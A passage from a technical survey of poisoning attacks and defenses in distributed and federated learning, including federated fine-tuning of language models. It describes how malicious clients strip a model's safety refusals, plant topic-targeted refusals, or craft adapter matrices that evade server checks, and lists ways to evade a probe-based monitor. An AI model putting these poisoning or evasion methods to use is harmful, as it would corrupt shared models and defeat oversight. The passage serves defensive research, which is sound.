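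Kardam's other filter limits how often the server accepts gradients from each client, because a malicious client could send more than anyone else. Among any $2f+1$ gradients that the server accepts in a row, most must come from honest clients. Since the server doesn't know which clients are honest, it must accept at most one gradient from each client in that span. With $f = 3$, a client can supply only one of any seven consecutive accepted gradients, so a fast honest client may lose most of its work. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the filter as potentially too harsh for asynchronous systems.

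*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) tested Kardam on CIFAR-10 with three and six malicious clients. Training did not converge when these clients sent reversed gradients. With three malicious clients, Kardam rejected about the same share of honest gradients as malicious ones.

### Server data and buffers

*Zeno++* (2019) criticizes Kardam for requiring that fewer than a third of the clients be malicious. Its own method needs no honest majority because the server holds some clean data. When a gradient arrives, the server estimates how much applying it would lower the loss on these data and rejects it if the estimate is too low.

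AFLGuard, which Fang, Liu and colleagues presented in 2022, also uses clean data but compares updates instead of losses. The server computes its own update $\Delta_0$ and accepts a client's update only if

$$\|\Delta_i - \Delta_0\| \le \lambda\,\|\Delta_0\|$$

If $\lambda$ is less than 1, every accepted update points within 90 degrees of the server's. Both methods test an update's likely effect on the current model, so they don't need to distinguish harmful updates that are late from those that are malicious. In the example, both would reject the slow client's gradient of 1.0, which would push the model farther from the minimum. But honest clients with slow devices lose influence, and the model may then work poorly for them if their data are unusual.

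Buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD) needs no data on the server. The server assigns each client to one of $B$ buffers and averages the gradients that arrive in each buffer. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server combines the $B$ averages with the median or another robust rule, updates the model and empties the buffers. With a single buffer and no robust rule, this is ordinary asynchronous training.

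Each malicious client can contaminate only the buffer it is assigned to, however often it reports. The median of ten buffers can therefore withstand three malicious clients, but six could contaminate a majority of the buffers, so the server would need at least 13 to withstand them. More buffers take longer to fill, and the gradients in them become older while the server waits. If all the clients assigned to one buffer stop reporting, training stalls until the server reassigns some of the other clients to it.

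### Training language models over the open internet

Some projects train large language models with contributions from anyone who has suitable hardware. One participant can run many accounts, so it isn't safe to assume that most accounts are honest. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, the Templar project's system for checking contributions. Gauntlet ran on the Bittensor blockchain during the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Participants needed no registration or approval, and the system paid them in tokens according to how useful their updates were. Payment encourages useful work but also gives people a reason to fake it, for instance by copying someone else's update.

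*Covenant-72B* (2026) uses Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. A validator, which evaluates the updates, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Each participant receives part of the training data, which may overlap with other participants' parts, and submits an update.
2. The validator runs quick checks, such as whether the participant is online and working from the current model.
3. It measures the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying a participant's update. The difference is the main part of that participant's score.
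4. It selects the round's contributors by score. There are always slightly more participants than places, so others can quickly replace anyone who drops out.
5. Before aggregation, it scales the updates relative to their median length, so that no single large one dominates.

Assigning data to each participant makes it harder to copy updates. An update should improve the model most on the data used to compute it, so a copied update should help most on another participant's data.

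The loss test resembles Zeno++ and, like it, doesn't depend on how many participants are honest. But like other tests of loss on clean data, it probably won't stop a well-made backdoor, and scaling by length wouldn't remove one either.

Participants also have to trust whoever evaluates their updates. *PoCQ* (2026), a defense for decentralized training in health care, describes a "bad-mouthing" attack in which malicious validators collude to vote against honest clients' valid updates. Using several validators instead of one therefore helps only if enough of them are honest.

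*Agora* (2026) describes an open training run that divided the model into successive stages, with nodes working on different stages sending each other intermediate results. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text. The project's operators ran a small number of additional nodes. Gauntlet's loss test would not transfer directly to this design because it requires an update to the whole model from each participant. A malicious node could also corrupt the intermediate results it passes on, causing other nodes to compute harmful updates even though they follow the protocol.

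## Malicious clients in the fine-tuning of large language models

Open training runs on the internet build language models from scratch, but a hospital or company is more likely to fine-tune a finished model on its own examples. In federated instruction tuning, several organizations fine-tune a model together, with each client training on its own pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Some of these pairs may teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a malicious client can influence which requests the model answers as well as how well it answers them.

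### Low-rank adapters

Sending updates for billions of parameters in every round would be slow and expensive. Federated fine-tuning therefore often uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

up to a constant scaling factor. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is often between 8 and 32. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, a client trains and sends 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

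The server should add the average of the clients' products, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_iA_i$, to the model. Many systems instead average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and multiply the two averages, which gives a different result. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client sends $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another sends $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both products are 1, so their average is also 1. But the $B$s and the $A$s each average to 0, so the model doesn't change.

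*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) breaks the product of the averages into its parts. For $n$ equally weighted clients,

$$\bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i B_iA_i + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \ne j} B_iA_j$$

With ten clients, only a tenth of the total weight goes to the products that clients trained. The rest goes to 90 products that combine one client's $B$ with another's $A$. These mixed products do little harm if the clients' matrices are nearly the same, but they can matter a lot if the matrices differ.

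Servers average the matrices separately because clients need an $A$ and a $B$ to continue training, and, as *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains, they cannot recover such a pair from the averaged product. The average of ten products of rank 8 can have a rank of up to 80. There are several ways around this:

- *FLoRA* (2024) stacks the clients' matrices into larger ones, whose product is exactly the sum of the clients' products. In the example, the stacked matrices are $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their product is $1 + 1 = 2$.
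- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the matrices separately and adds the remaining error to the frozen weights.
- *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) averages the products and then reduces the result to the original rank. On average, this kept 94.6% of the averaged update, measured by the energy of its singular values.

### Training on unsafe conversations

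*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works with unmodified training software. Malicious clients train on dangerous requests paired with responses that comply with them. They can take the pairs from public safety datasets, which include examples labeled as unsafe, or generate them with another language model. This is data poisoning, because each malicious client sends the update its training produces unaltered.

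In the main experiment, ten clients fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 rounds. Three clients were malicious, and the server picked three of the ten clients for each round. The honest clients in the table below trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. Ye and colleagues then gave the final model a set of harmful requests and used another model to judge its responses. The table shows the share judged safe:

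| Method | Public unsafe data | Generated unsafe data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Plain average | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| Median | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 9.6% |
| Krum | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 25.4% | 12.1% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 12.1% |
| Plain average, repaired after training | 84.2% | 83.1% |

The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions hardly changed, so an operator who tested only those would not notice the attack. The attack also worked in larger groups of clients. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, the share of safe responses fell from 54.6% to 9.4%.

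Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the robust aggregation rules to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Honest clients mostly teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to do the same for dangerous questions. In a run with four malicious clients out of ten, comparing the similarity between updates did not reveal a separate malicious group, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

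The small rounds also put the robust rules at a disadvantage. When a server picks three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, the malicious clients form a majority in about 18% of rounds. Krum is guaranteed to withstand one attacker only if a round has at least five clients. The results also depend on the model. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two newer models, again with three clients per round. Robust rules did little for Llama3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, with generated unsafe data, FLAME raised the share of safe responses from 31% to 69%, compared with 97% without an attack.

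Ye and colleagues propose repairing the model after training instead of looking for malicious clients. The server fine-tunes the final model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair ordinary questions with helpful answers and dangerous requests with refusals. For the figures in the table, a separate language model wrote the examples. Against the public unsafe data, the repaired model gave safe responses 72.9% of the time when the examples came from the model being repaired, and 44.2% of the time when they came from an existing dataset.

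The model repaired with the separately written examples was safer than the one that nobody had attacked, so the extra training may be worthwhile even without an attack. But the training works because the server knows which behavior to correct. Writing examples against a backdoor would be much harder if the server didn't know its trigger.

### Refusals on chosen topics

An attacker can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), a malicious client trains on questions about a chosen topic, each paired with a polite refusal. For some topics, it also trains on the same questions about comparable topics, paired with normal answers, so that the model learns to refuse questions about the chosen topic rather than all questions of that kind. The targets included questions about men, questions about the US Democratic Party,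 and questions typical of lawyers or gamers.

Such refusals can amount to discrimination. In a test without federated learning, poisoning 1% of the training data made a medical chatbot refuse 23% of questions from patients of one ethnic group, while it rarely refused the same questions from others.

For the federated tests, Al Mamun and colleagues typically used ten clients that all took part in each of 30 rounds, again with Llama2-7B. They compared data poisoning with a version they call model poisoning, in which the malicious client also changes its training objective by multiplying the loss on every targeted example by a weight $P > 1$. This gives the targeted examples more influence on the update.

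Refusals became more common as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 20%. With 10% malicious clients, the model refused 58.75% of targeted questions after data poisoning and 66.25% after model poisoning. With two malicious clients out of ten, it refused 95% and 98% of questions about the Democratic Party, respectively. The changed objective also made the attack more precise, since the model refused only 2% of questions on other topics, compared with 13% after data poisoning.

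The comparison probably understates what an attacker could gain by writing updates directly. Multiplying an example's loss by 3 has nearly the same effect as including the example three times, which a data-poisoning attacker could also do.

Multi-Krum lowered the refusal rate after data poisoning only from 95% to 92%, and none of three newer defenses brought it below 91%. If each rate comes from 100 test questions, as in the main evaluation, differences this small may be due to chance. In the same setting, existing defenses did stop attacks that used a trigger phrase, including attacks that made the model comply with harmful requests.

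Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are hard to detect because an aligned model already knows how to refuse. Suppose the model refuses a question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $q$. The smallest necessary change in its distribution of responses, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence from the original model of about 3.8 nats. Raising a new kind of answer from one in a million to 90% requires about 12.1 nats, and more if the attacker also wants exact wording.

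The paper's formal comparison is too broad, because it also covers cases in which the new answer was already more likely than a refusal and can therefore require less change. The measure also describes the model's responses, not the parameters that the server receives. But an experiment with Multi-Krum supports the main idea. The poisoned updates were closer to the previous round's global model than the honest updates were, so a defense that looks for unusually distant updates would have been unlikely to reject them.

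Further training on clean data weakens this attack but may not remove it. In a test without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, the model still refused between 19% and 27% of questions on the targeted topics.

### Attacks on the adapter matrices

Both of these attacks work through training. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, Gradient Assembly Poisoning, in which the client writes the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ directly. It targets servers that check $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product changes the model.

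Such a server can miss an attacker who coordinates the signs of the entries in the two matrices. Suppose the rank is 16 and every entry of both matrices is 1 or −1, so each entry of the product is a sum of 16 terms. With random signs, the terms partly cancel and the sum is typically about 4 in size, but an attacker can raise it to 16 by matching the signs. The matrices have the same norm in both cases, and none of their entries is unusually large.

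The attack has two stages:

1. Before federated training, the attacker fine-tunes an adapter of its own to give wrong answers. This produces a target for each matrix.
2. In each round, the malicious client chooses matrices that bring the clients' averages as close as possible to these targets. Each matrix must stay within a set distance of the client's previous one and of the average matrix. The client estimates these limits from the averages that the server sends out.

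(The paper writes the product as $AB$, swapping the names of the two matrices.) As published, the second stage moves each matrix toward its own target without optimizing the product. It therefore resembles earlier attacks that stay within the normal range of honest updates, and the experiments don't show how much the attacker gains from the separate checks.

If a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, separate averaging gives the product of the malicious clients' average matrices a weight of only $p^2$. With two malicious clients out of ten, that is 4%, whereas their products would get 20% if the server averaged products. Another 32% goes to products that combine a malicious matrix with an honest one. An attacker that knows the recent averages can take these mixed products into account when choosing its matrices.

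Dong and colleagues tested the attack with two malicious clients out of ten, all of which took part in every round. BLEU measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Perplexity is higher when a text is less fluent. The last column gives the share of answers with openly malicious content. Each cell shows the value without and with the attack:

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Malicious answers |
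|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |

The attack degraded ChatGLM-6B most and also more than tripled the grammatical errors in its answers. The results for the other models are mixed. The paper's text gives LLaMA-13B's BLEU score as 0.83 without the attack and 0.71 with it, but its table shows a higher score with the attack. The paper's headline figure, an 833% rise in factual errors, is for LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering, where the share of corrupted answers rose from 0.81% to 7.56%.

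A limit on each matrix's distance from the average detected none of the malicious updates, and FoolsGold detected 1.2%. A third method, based on finding unusual directions among the updates, also detected none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest updates. None of these methods were applied to the product of the LoRA matrices. Dong and colleagues suggest that servers should check the product, but warn that this would sacrifice some of LoRA's efficiency.

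The extra cost can be small, because a server can compare two products without calculating either of them. Their inner product is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\left((B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\right)$$

and both matrices in parentheses have only $r$ rows and columns. For 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $r = 16$, this takes about 2 million multiplications, while forming a single product takes 268 million. The server can calculate lengths, distances and angles from these inner products, which is enough for norm bounding, Krum or FLTrust.

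Checking the product may still not be enough. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AugMP, an attack on systems whose server measures distances and similarities between the products themselves. AugMP uses a graph neural network to learn how the features of honest updates vary together. It then generates malicious updates that follow the same pattern and adjusts them to do as much damage as possible within limits on distance and similarity. In tests with three language models on sorting news articles and questions by topic, AugMP lowered the global model's accuracy by up to 26%. However, the attacker must see some of the honest clients' updates, which a deployed system would normally hide from it.

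### Recognizing malicious clients from their adapters

Safe-FedLLM, the defense by Tao and colleagues, looks for signs of unsafe training in the adapters. Before federated training begins, the server collects adapter updates from simulated honest and malicious clients and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe examines only the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. It joins these changes into a single vector, scales that vector to length 1 to get $\tilde{x}$, and calculates the probability that the client is malicious:

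$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $a$ and $c$ are the probe's trained parameters. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average and skips the round if nearly all the selected clients look malicious.

There are three versions. The client-level version checks the adapter at the end of a client's local training, and the step-level version checks it after each training step. In the shadow-level version, every client also trains a second adapter that serves only for inspection and never enters the global model. The table gives the share of safe responses when three of ten clients trained on public unsafe data:

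| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain average | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6% | 59.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 77.1% | 96.9% |

On Llama3.1-8B, the shadow-level version identified every malicious client without flagging any honest ones. It still kept 75.4% of responses safe when half the clients were malicious. These results show that honest and malicious updates can differ consistently even when the distances between them do little to tell them apart. But the probe's training examples came from different parts of the same datasets the clients used. The tests therefore don't show whether the probe would detect other unsafe data or accept honest clients from an unfamiliar field.

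Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the probe, and the design suggests several ways to evade it:

- A malicious client could train the shadow adapter on clean conversations and the real one on unsafe ones. The shadow-level version is the only one that worked well on both models, and it relies on clients to train both adapters on the same data.
- An attacker could train the first layer's $B$ matrices honestly and confine the attack to the other layers.
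- The client-level and step-level versions stop updating their trust in each client after 20 of the 100 rounds, because the probe becomes less accurate as the model changes. A client could behave honestly until then and attack afterward.

The probe also requires all clients to start from the adapter values the server used to train it, and each new base model needs its own probe. The shadow adapter raises the GPU memory used in training from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

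The classifier may also miss subtler attacks. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, another classifier that inspects adapters, on ten adapters poisoned to make a model refuse chosen topics. It labeled all ten as harmless, although its training data included similar adapters that targeted other topics. It did recognize adapters poisoned in other ways.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs no labeled examples. The server looks only at changes in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the model, and compares them with the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. If the clients in a round appear to form two groups, it keeps the group closer to the usual values. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of which trained on false target words, models trained with FedLNS predicted text better than those trained with six other defenses. Li and colleagues exclude attackers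 who imitate honest changes in these layers. They trained whole models from scratch, whereas standard LoRA freezes the normalization layers, so the server would have no changes to compare.

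## How many malicious clients a deployed system faces

In most tests so far, attackers controlled 5% to 40% of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of them would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, use this example to argue that research on poisoning has mostly studied attackers who could hardly exist. *Decoding FL Defenses* similarly surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found that only 24% tested cross-device training, the kind used for phones.

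### What it costs to hack phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues propose that realistic tests with phones should assume an attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients if the attacker can only poison data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker controls the training software. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20 to 50%. The proposed limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from counts of hacked phones.

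The main argument for the lower limit is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove the operating system's restrictions, pay for access to phones that someone else has infected, or infect phones through a popular app. The malware would have to evade antivirus software and Android's own checks. The attacker might also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access to people's phones could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

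Even so, 0.01% can mean a large number of phones or a fairly cheap attack. For a billion phones, it is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Google's Japanese keyboard model had 35.5 million available phones, so 0.01% is 3,550 phones, or about $89,000 at the same price, before paying any engineers.

### Plain averaging with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three datasets: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). In the model-poisoning attack, malicious clients trained the model to make more errors and multiplied the resulting update by an enormous factor, such as $10^{20}$. In the data-poisoning attack, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 examples with false labels. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

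| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" based on this evidence. That description is hard to reconcile with a loss of ten percentage points on FEMNIST, since in the same paper they treat even smaller losses as significant for a deployed system. In a later section, they report a FEMNIST loss of only about two points, from 82.3%, which would fit the description better. They do not explain the difference.

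Their accuracy measure also makes plain averaging look better than it is, because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, not its final accuracy. On FEMNIST, each round had about a 0.5% chance of including a malicious client. A run of 500 rounds would therefore have about a 92% chance of at least one malicious update, but the first would arrive after 200 rounds on average, when the model had already learned a good deal. That update would then ruin the model, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that one such client "prevents any further learning of the global model".

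The published figures therefore mostly show how good the model became before the attack reached it. An operator could recover that model by saving earlier versions and testing them, but plain averaging alone would usually produce a useless one. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) raise the related objection that security concerns the worst case, and that a hacked client can do serious damage if the server picks it near the end of training.

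Shejwalkar and colleagues credit the robustness of averaging to random selection, because most rounds in their tests contained no attacker. This protection weakens as rounds get larger. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, about 48% of rounds with 6,500 phones would include at least one, and training by plain averaging would make little progress. They acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective against averaging, but their tests used at most 50 clients per round by default.

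The results also don't cover backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, eight of about 80,000 users were enough to plant one. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Simple defenses at realistic shares

The case for simple defenses is much stronger. When the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, untargeted attacks within the proposed limits reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the reduction stayed below one point in most settings.

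A slow attack could add up over time, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than five points. At 10% malicious clients, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR-10. Because norm bounding takes hardly more computation than averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether large deployments need a more elaborate defense against untargeted attacks.

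Limiting how many examples each client may use was often enough to defend against data poisoning. Honest clients held about 20 examples each on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. With 1% of clients malicious, false labels had a negligible effect on both datasets under every aggregation rule tested, including averaging, even when each attacker used 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client. A phone's training software can enforce such a limit because an attacker who only poisons data does not change the software.

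*Decoding FL Defenses* reports a larger test of plain averaging, with 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow as clients. The server trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds of 50 clients each. The malicious clients used the attack by Fang and colleagues that pushes parameters in the wrong direction. It did great damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would require an attacker to control more than 60,000 devices. The paper gives the threshold for no impact on averaging as 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

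This result reflects the particular attack and optimizer more than averaging in general, so it does not show that averaging can withstand any update from a few clients. With 5% of clients malicious, a round of 50 contains 2.5 of them on average, and a single huge update would be enough to wreck an ordinary average. The malicious updates may have been moderate in size. The server also used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the size of recent updates, so even a huge update could move the model only a limited distance.

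### What the software platforms offer

Simple defenses help only if operators use them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing 14 software platforms for running or simulating federated learning. The table lists robust aggregation rules for only three: Krum for IBM's platform, and both Krum and Bulyan for Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source Flower. It lists no defense against poisoning for the other 11, which include Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE.

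The table may understate the protection available. Twelve of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, and the versions that protect a client's whole contribution normally limit the length of its update. But a platform's list of features doesn't show which ones operators turn on. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications.

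### How random selection limits coordinated attacks

Some attacks need several malicious clients in the same round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round. Their calculation treats the ten picks as independent. Since a server doesn't pick the same client twice in a round, 69 are enough. With only ten malicious clients, four or more would appear in less than 1% of rounds.

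But many attacks need only one malicious client at a time. With ten malicious clients out of 100, about 67% of rounds include at least one. If any of the ten can continue the attack, it has about a 13% chance of lasting five rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues also calculate a chance for a five-round attack, but their figure is only $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, which is the chance that the server picks one particular client all five times.

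Chen and colleagues built a software library called TFLlib to test backdoors under less uniform conditions. Their experiments used six datasets of images, text and tables, and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. In the "practical" setting, clients had different mixtures of data, some did less training because their devices were slow, and some lost their connection before reporting. In the "ideal" setting, data and devices were uniform, except that the handwriting data stayed divided by writer. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training because the final round's rate can be unusually high or low.

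In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On hospital records from Texas, the edge-case backdoor still worked consistently, but model replacement, Neurotoxin and the distributed backdoor did much worse.
- On shopping records, the distributed backdoor reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
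- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Success rates also fluctuated more from round to round, and adding malicious clients did not always raise them, so backdoors became less reliable but did not disappear.

The experiments give only a partial picture of real deployments. The server always used plain averaging with no defense, and the paper leaves out the results for untargeted attacks. As Chen and colleagues define them, the two settings differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of random selection. They call 1 to 10% malicious clients practical, but this is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) also say in *BadSampler* that they follow production settings, but they allow up to 10% malicious clients.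 Their attack uses only correctly labeled data, but the attacker must replace the part of the client's software that chooses training examples.

### Fake clients

An attacker may be able to use fake clients instead of hacking phones. Cao and Gong point out that one computer can run several Android emulators, each posing as a separate phone. The attacker fully controls the emulated phones and doesn't have to hide from a phone's owner. Fake clients have no real training data, but they receive the global model.

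Their attack, MPAF, uses only this model. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

$$\Delta_i = \lambda(w' - w_t)$$

with a large $\lambda$, a million by default. The target never changes, so the malicious updates keep pulling the global model toward the same place. In tests with 1,000 honest clients, ten fake ones were enough to reduce plain averaging to guessing. With 100 fake clients, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 32 percentage points on the shopping data, compared with at most 4 points for random noise or reversed updates. Random selection gave little protection, because the fake clients made up the same share of each round on average.

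Adding norm bounding to the trimmed mean reduced but did not eliminate the damage. On pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack was at most 68% at any length limit, compared with 85% with neither an attack nor a limit. Tighter limits weakened the attack further but also shortened honest updates, which made the model less accurate.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compare the cost of fake and hacked clients. They assume an attacker can buy control of an infected device for $1 and that one in 100 of these devices runs the target app, so a client with real data costs $100 and a fake one $1. They also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker hacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on their pictures and gives the generated pictures to fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like and adapt to the server's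 rule.

The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by on CIFAR-10 when 10% of all clients were malicious. Before the attack there were 1,000 honest clients, and the server picked 25 clients per round.

| Malicious clients | Price | Median | Norm bounding | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake, using MPAF | $112 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 hacked, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 29.4 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
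| 5 hacked, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 hacked | $10,000 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

Multi-Krum easily rejected the simplest fake clients, but not those that had learned from five real ones. The stronger attack depended on the image generator. When the fake clients reused the five clients' original pictures instead, Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points.

Norm bounding becomes less effective late in training. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, and after about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds they were shorter than the server's limit. The server still scaled each fake update down only to that limit, so the fake clients gained influence. The results also depend on the task. On handwritten characters, the simplest fake clients reduced the median's accuracy by only 2.5 points when they made up 10% of all clients.

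These prices are assumptions, and the total cost grows with the number of honest clients. To make up 10% of the clients for the Japanese keyboard model, an attacker would need about 3.9 million fake phones that pass as genuine devices. Mozaffari and colleagues concede that an attacker cannot add fake clients on this scale to Gboard or Apple's assistant Siri, which have protections against them. They consider applications built on third-party software more vulnerable.

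Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that no clients are fake. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Fake accounts do exist on that scale, and the paper cites a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion of them in 2019. The 0.01% limit is therefore plausible only for a system that can verify that each client is a real device, which an open training run cannot do.

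### Organizations and insiders

The limits for phones cannot apply to a group of hospitals or banks. If the group has ten members, a single malicious one makes up 10% of the clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is still impractical here. Contracts bind the member organizations, professionals maintain their software, and anyone who broke in would risk criminal charges. An attacker would also have to stay inside an organization's systems throughout training, whereas an ordinary data breach can be over quickly. They therefore did not test model poisoning, but they did test data poisoning with 50 organizations, some of whose customers supplied false data. The false data had almost no effect under plain averaging, whether it was spread across all the organizations or concentrated in a few.

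This argument applies better to outside hackers than to a dishonest member, which already controls its own software. The paper's introduction gives competing banks as an example of clients that do not trust one another. A contract deters cheating only if the other members have some chance of detecting it, and secure aggregation makes detection harder.

Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at an app's developer might be able to corrupt more than 10% of the app's clients, but they add that such a person could probably control the server as well, in which case no aggregation rule would help. An employee at one hospital, however, could alter the hospital's updates without access to the server.

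### Evidence from real attacks

None of these studies documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. Their estimates of the threat are based on simulations, expert judgment and assumed prices. The simulations use public datasets because data from real deployments is private.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. An operator could easily overlook a small loss of accuracy or a backdoor, and secure aggregation would leave no individual updates to examine afterward.

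## Attacks and defenses compared under the same tests

Since nobody has documented an attack on a deployed system, researchers compare defenses in simulations, and most papers design their own. A defense can look strong because its inventors chose easy data or weak attacks. Two studies from 2025 examine this problem. Zhang and colleagues ran a common set of attacks against a common set of defenses in a benchmark called FLPoison. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed how 50 papers tested their defenses and repeated some of the tests under harder conditions.

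### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison combines 15 attacks with 17 defenses. Eight of the attacks are untargeted: random noise, sign flipping (reversed updates), *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation, the attack by Fang and colleagues, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic. The other seven are label flipping and six backdoor attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested every attack-defense pair on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and uneven client data, using both FedSGD and federated averaging, for eight settings per pair and 2,040 combinations in all.

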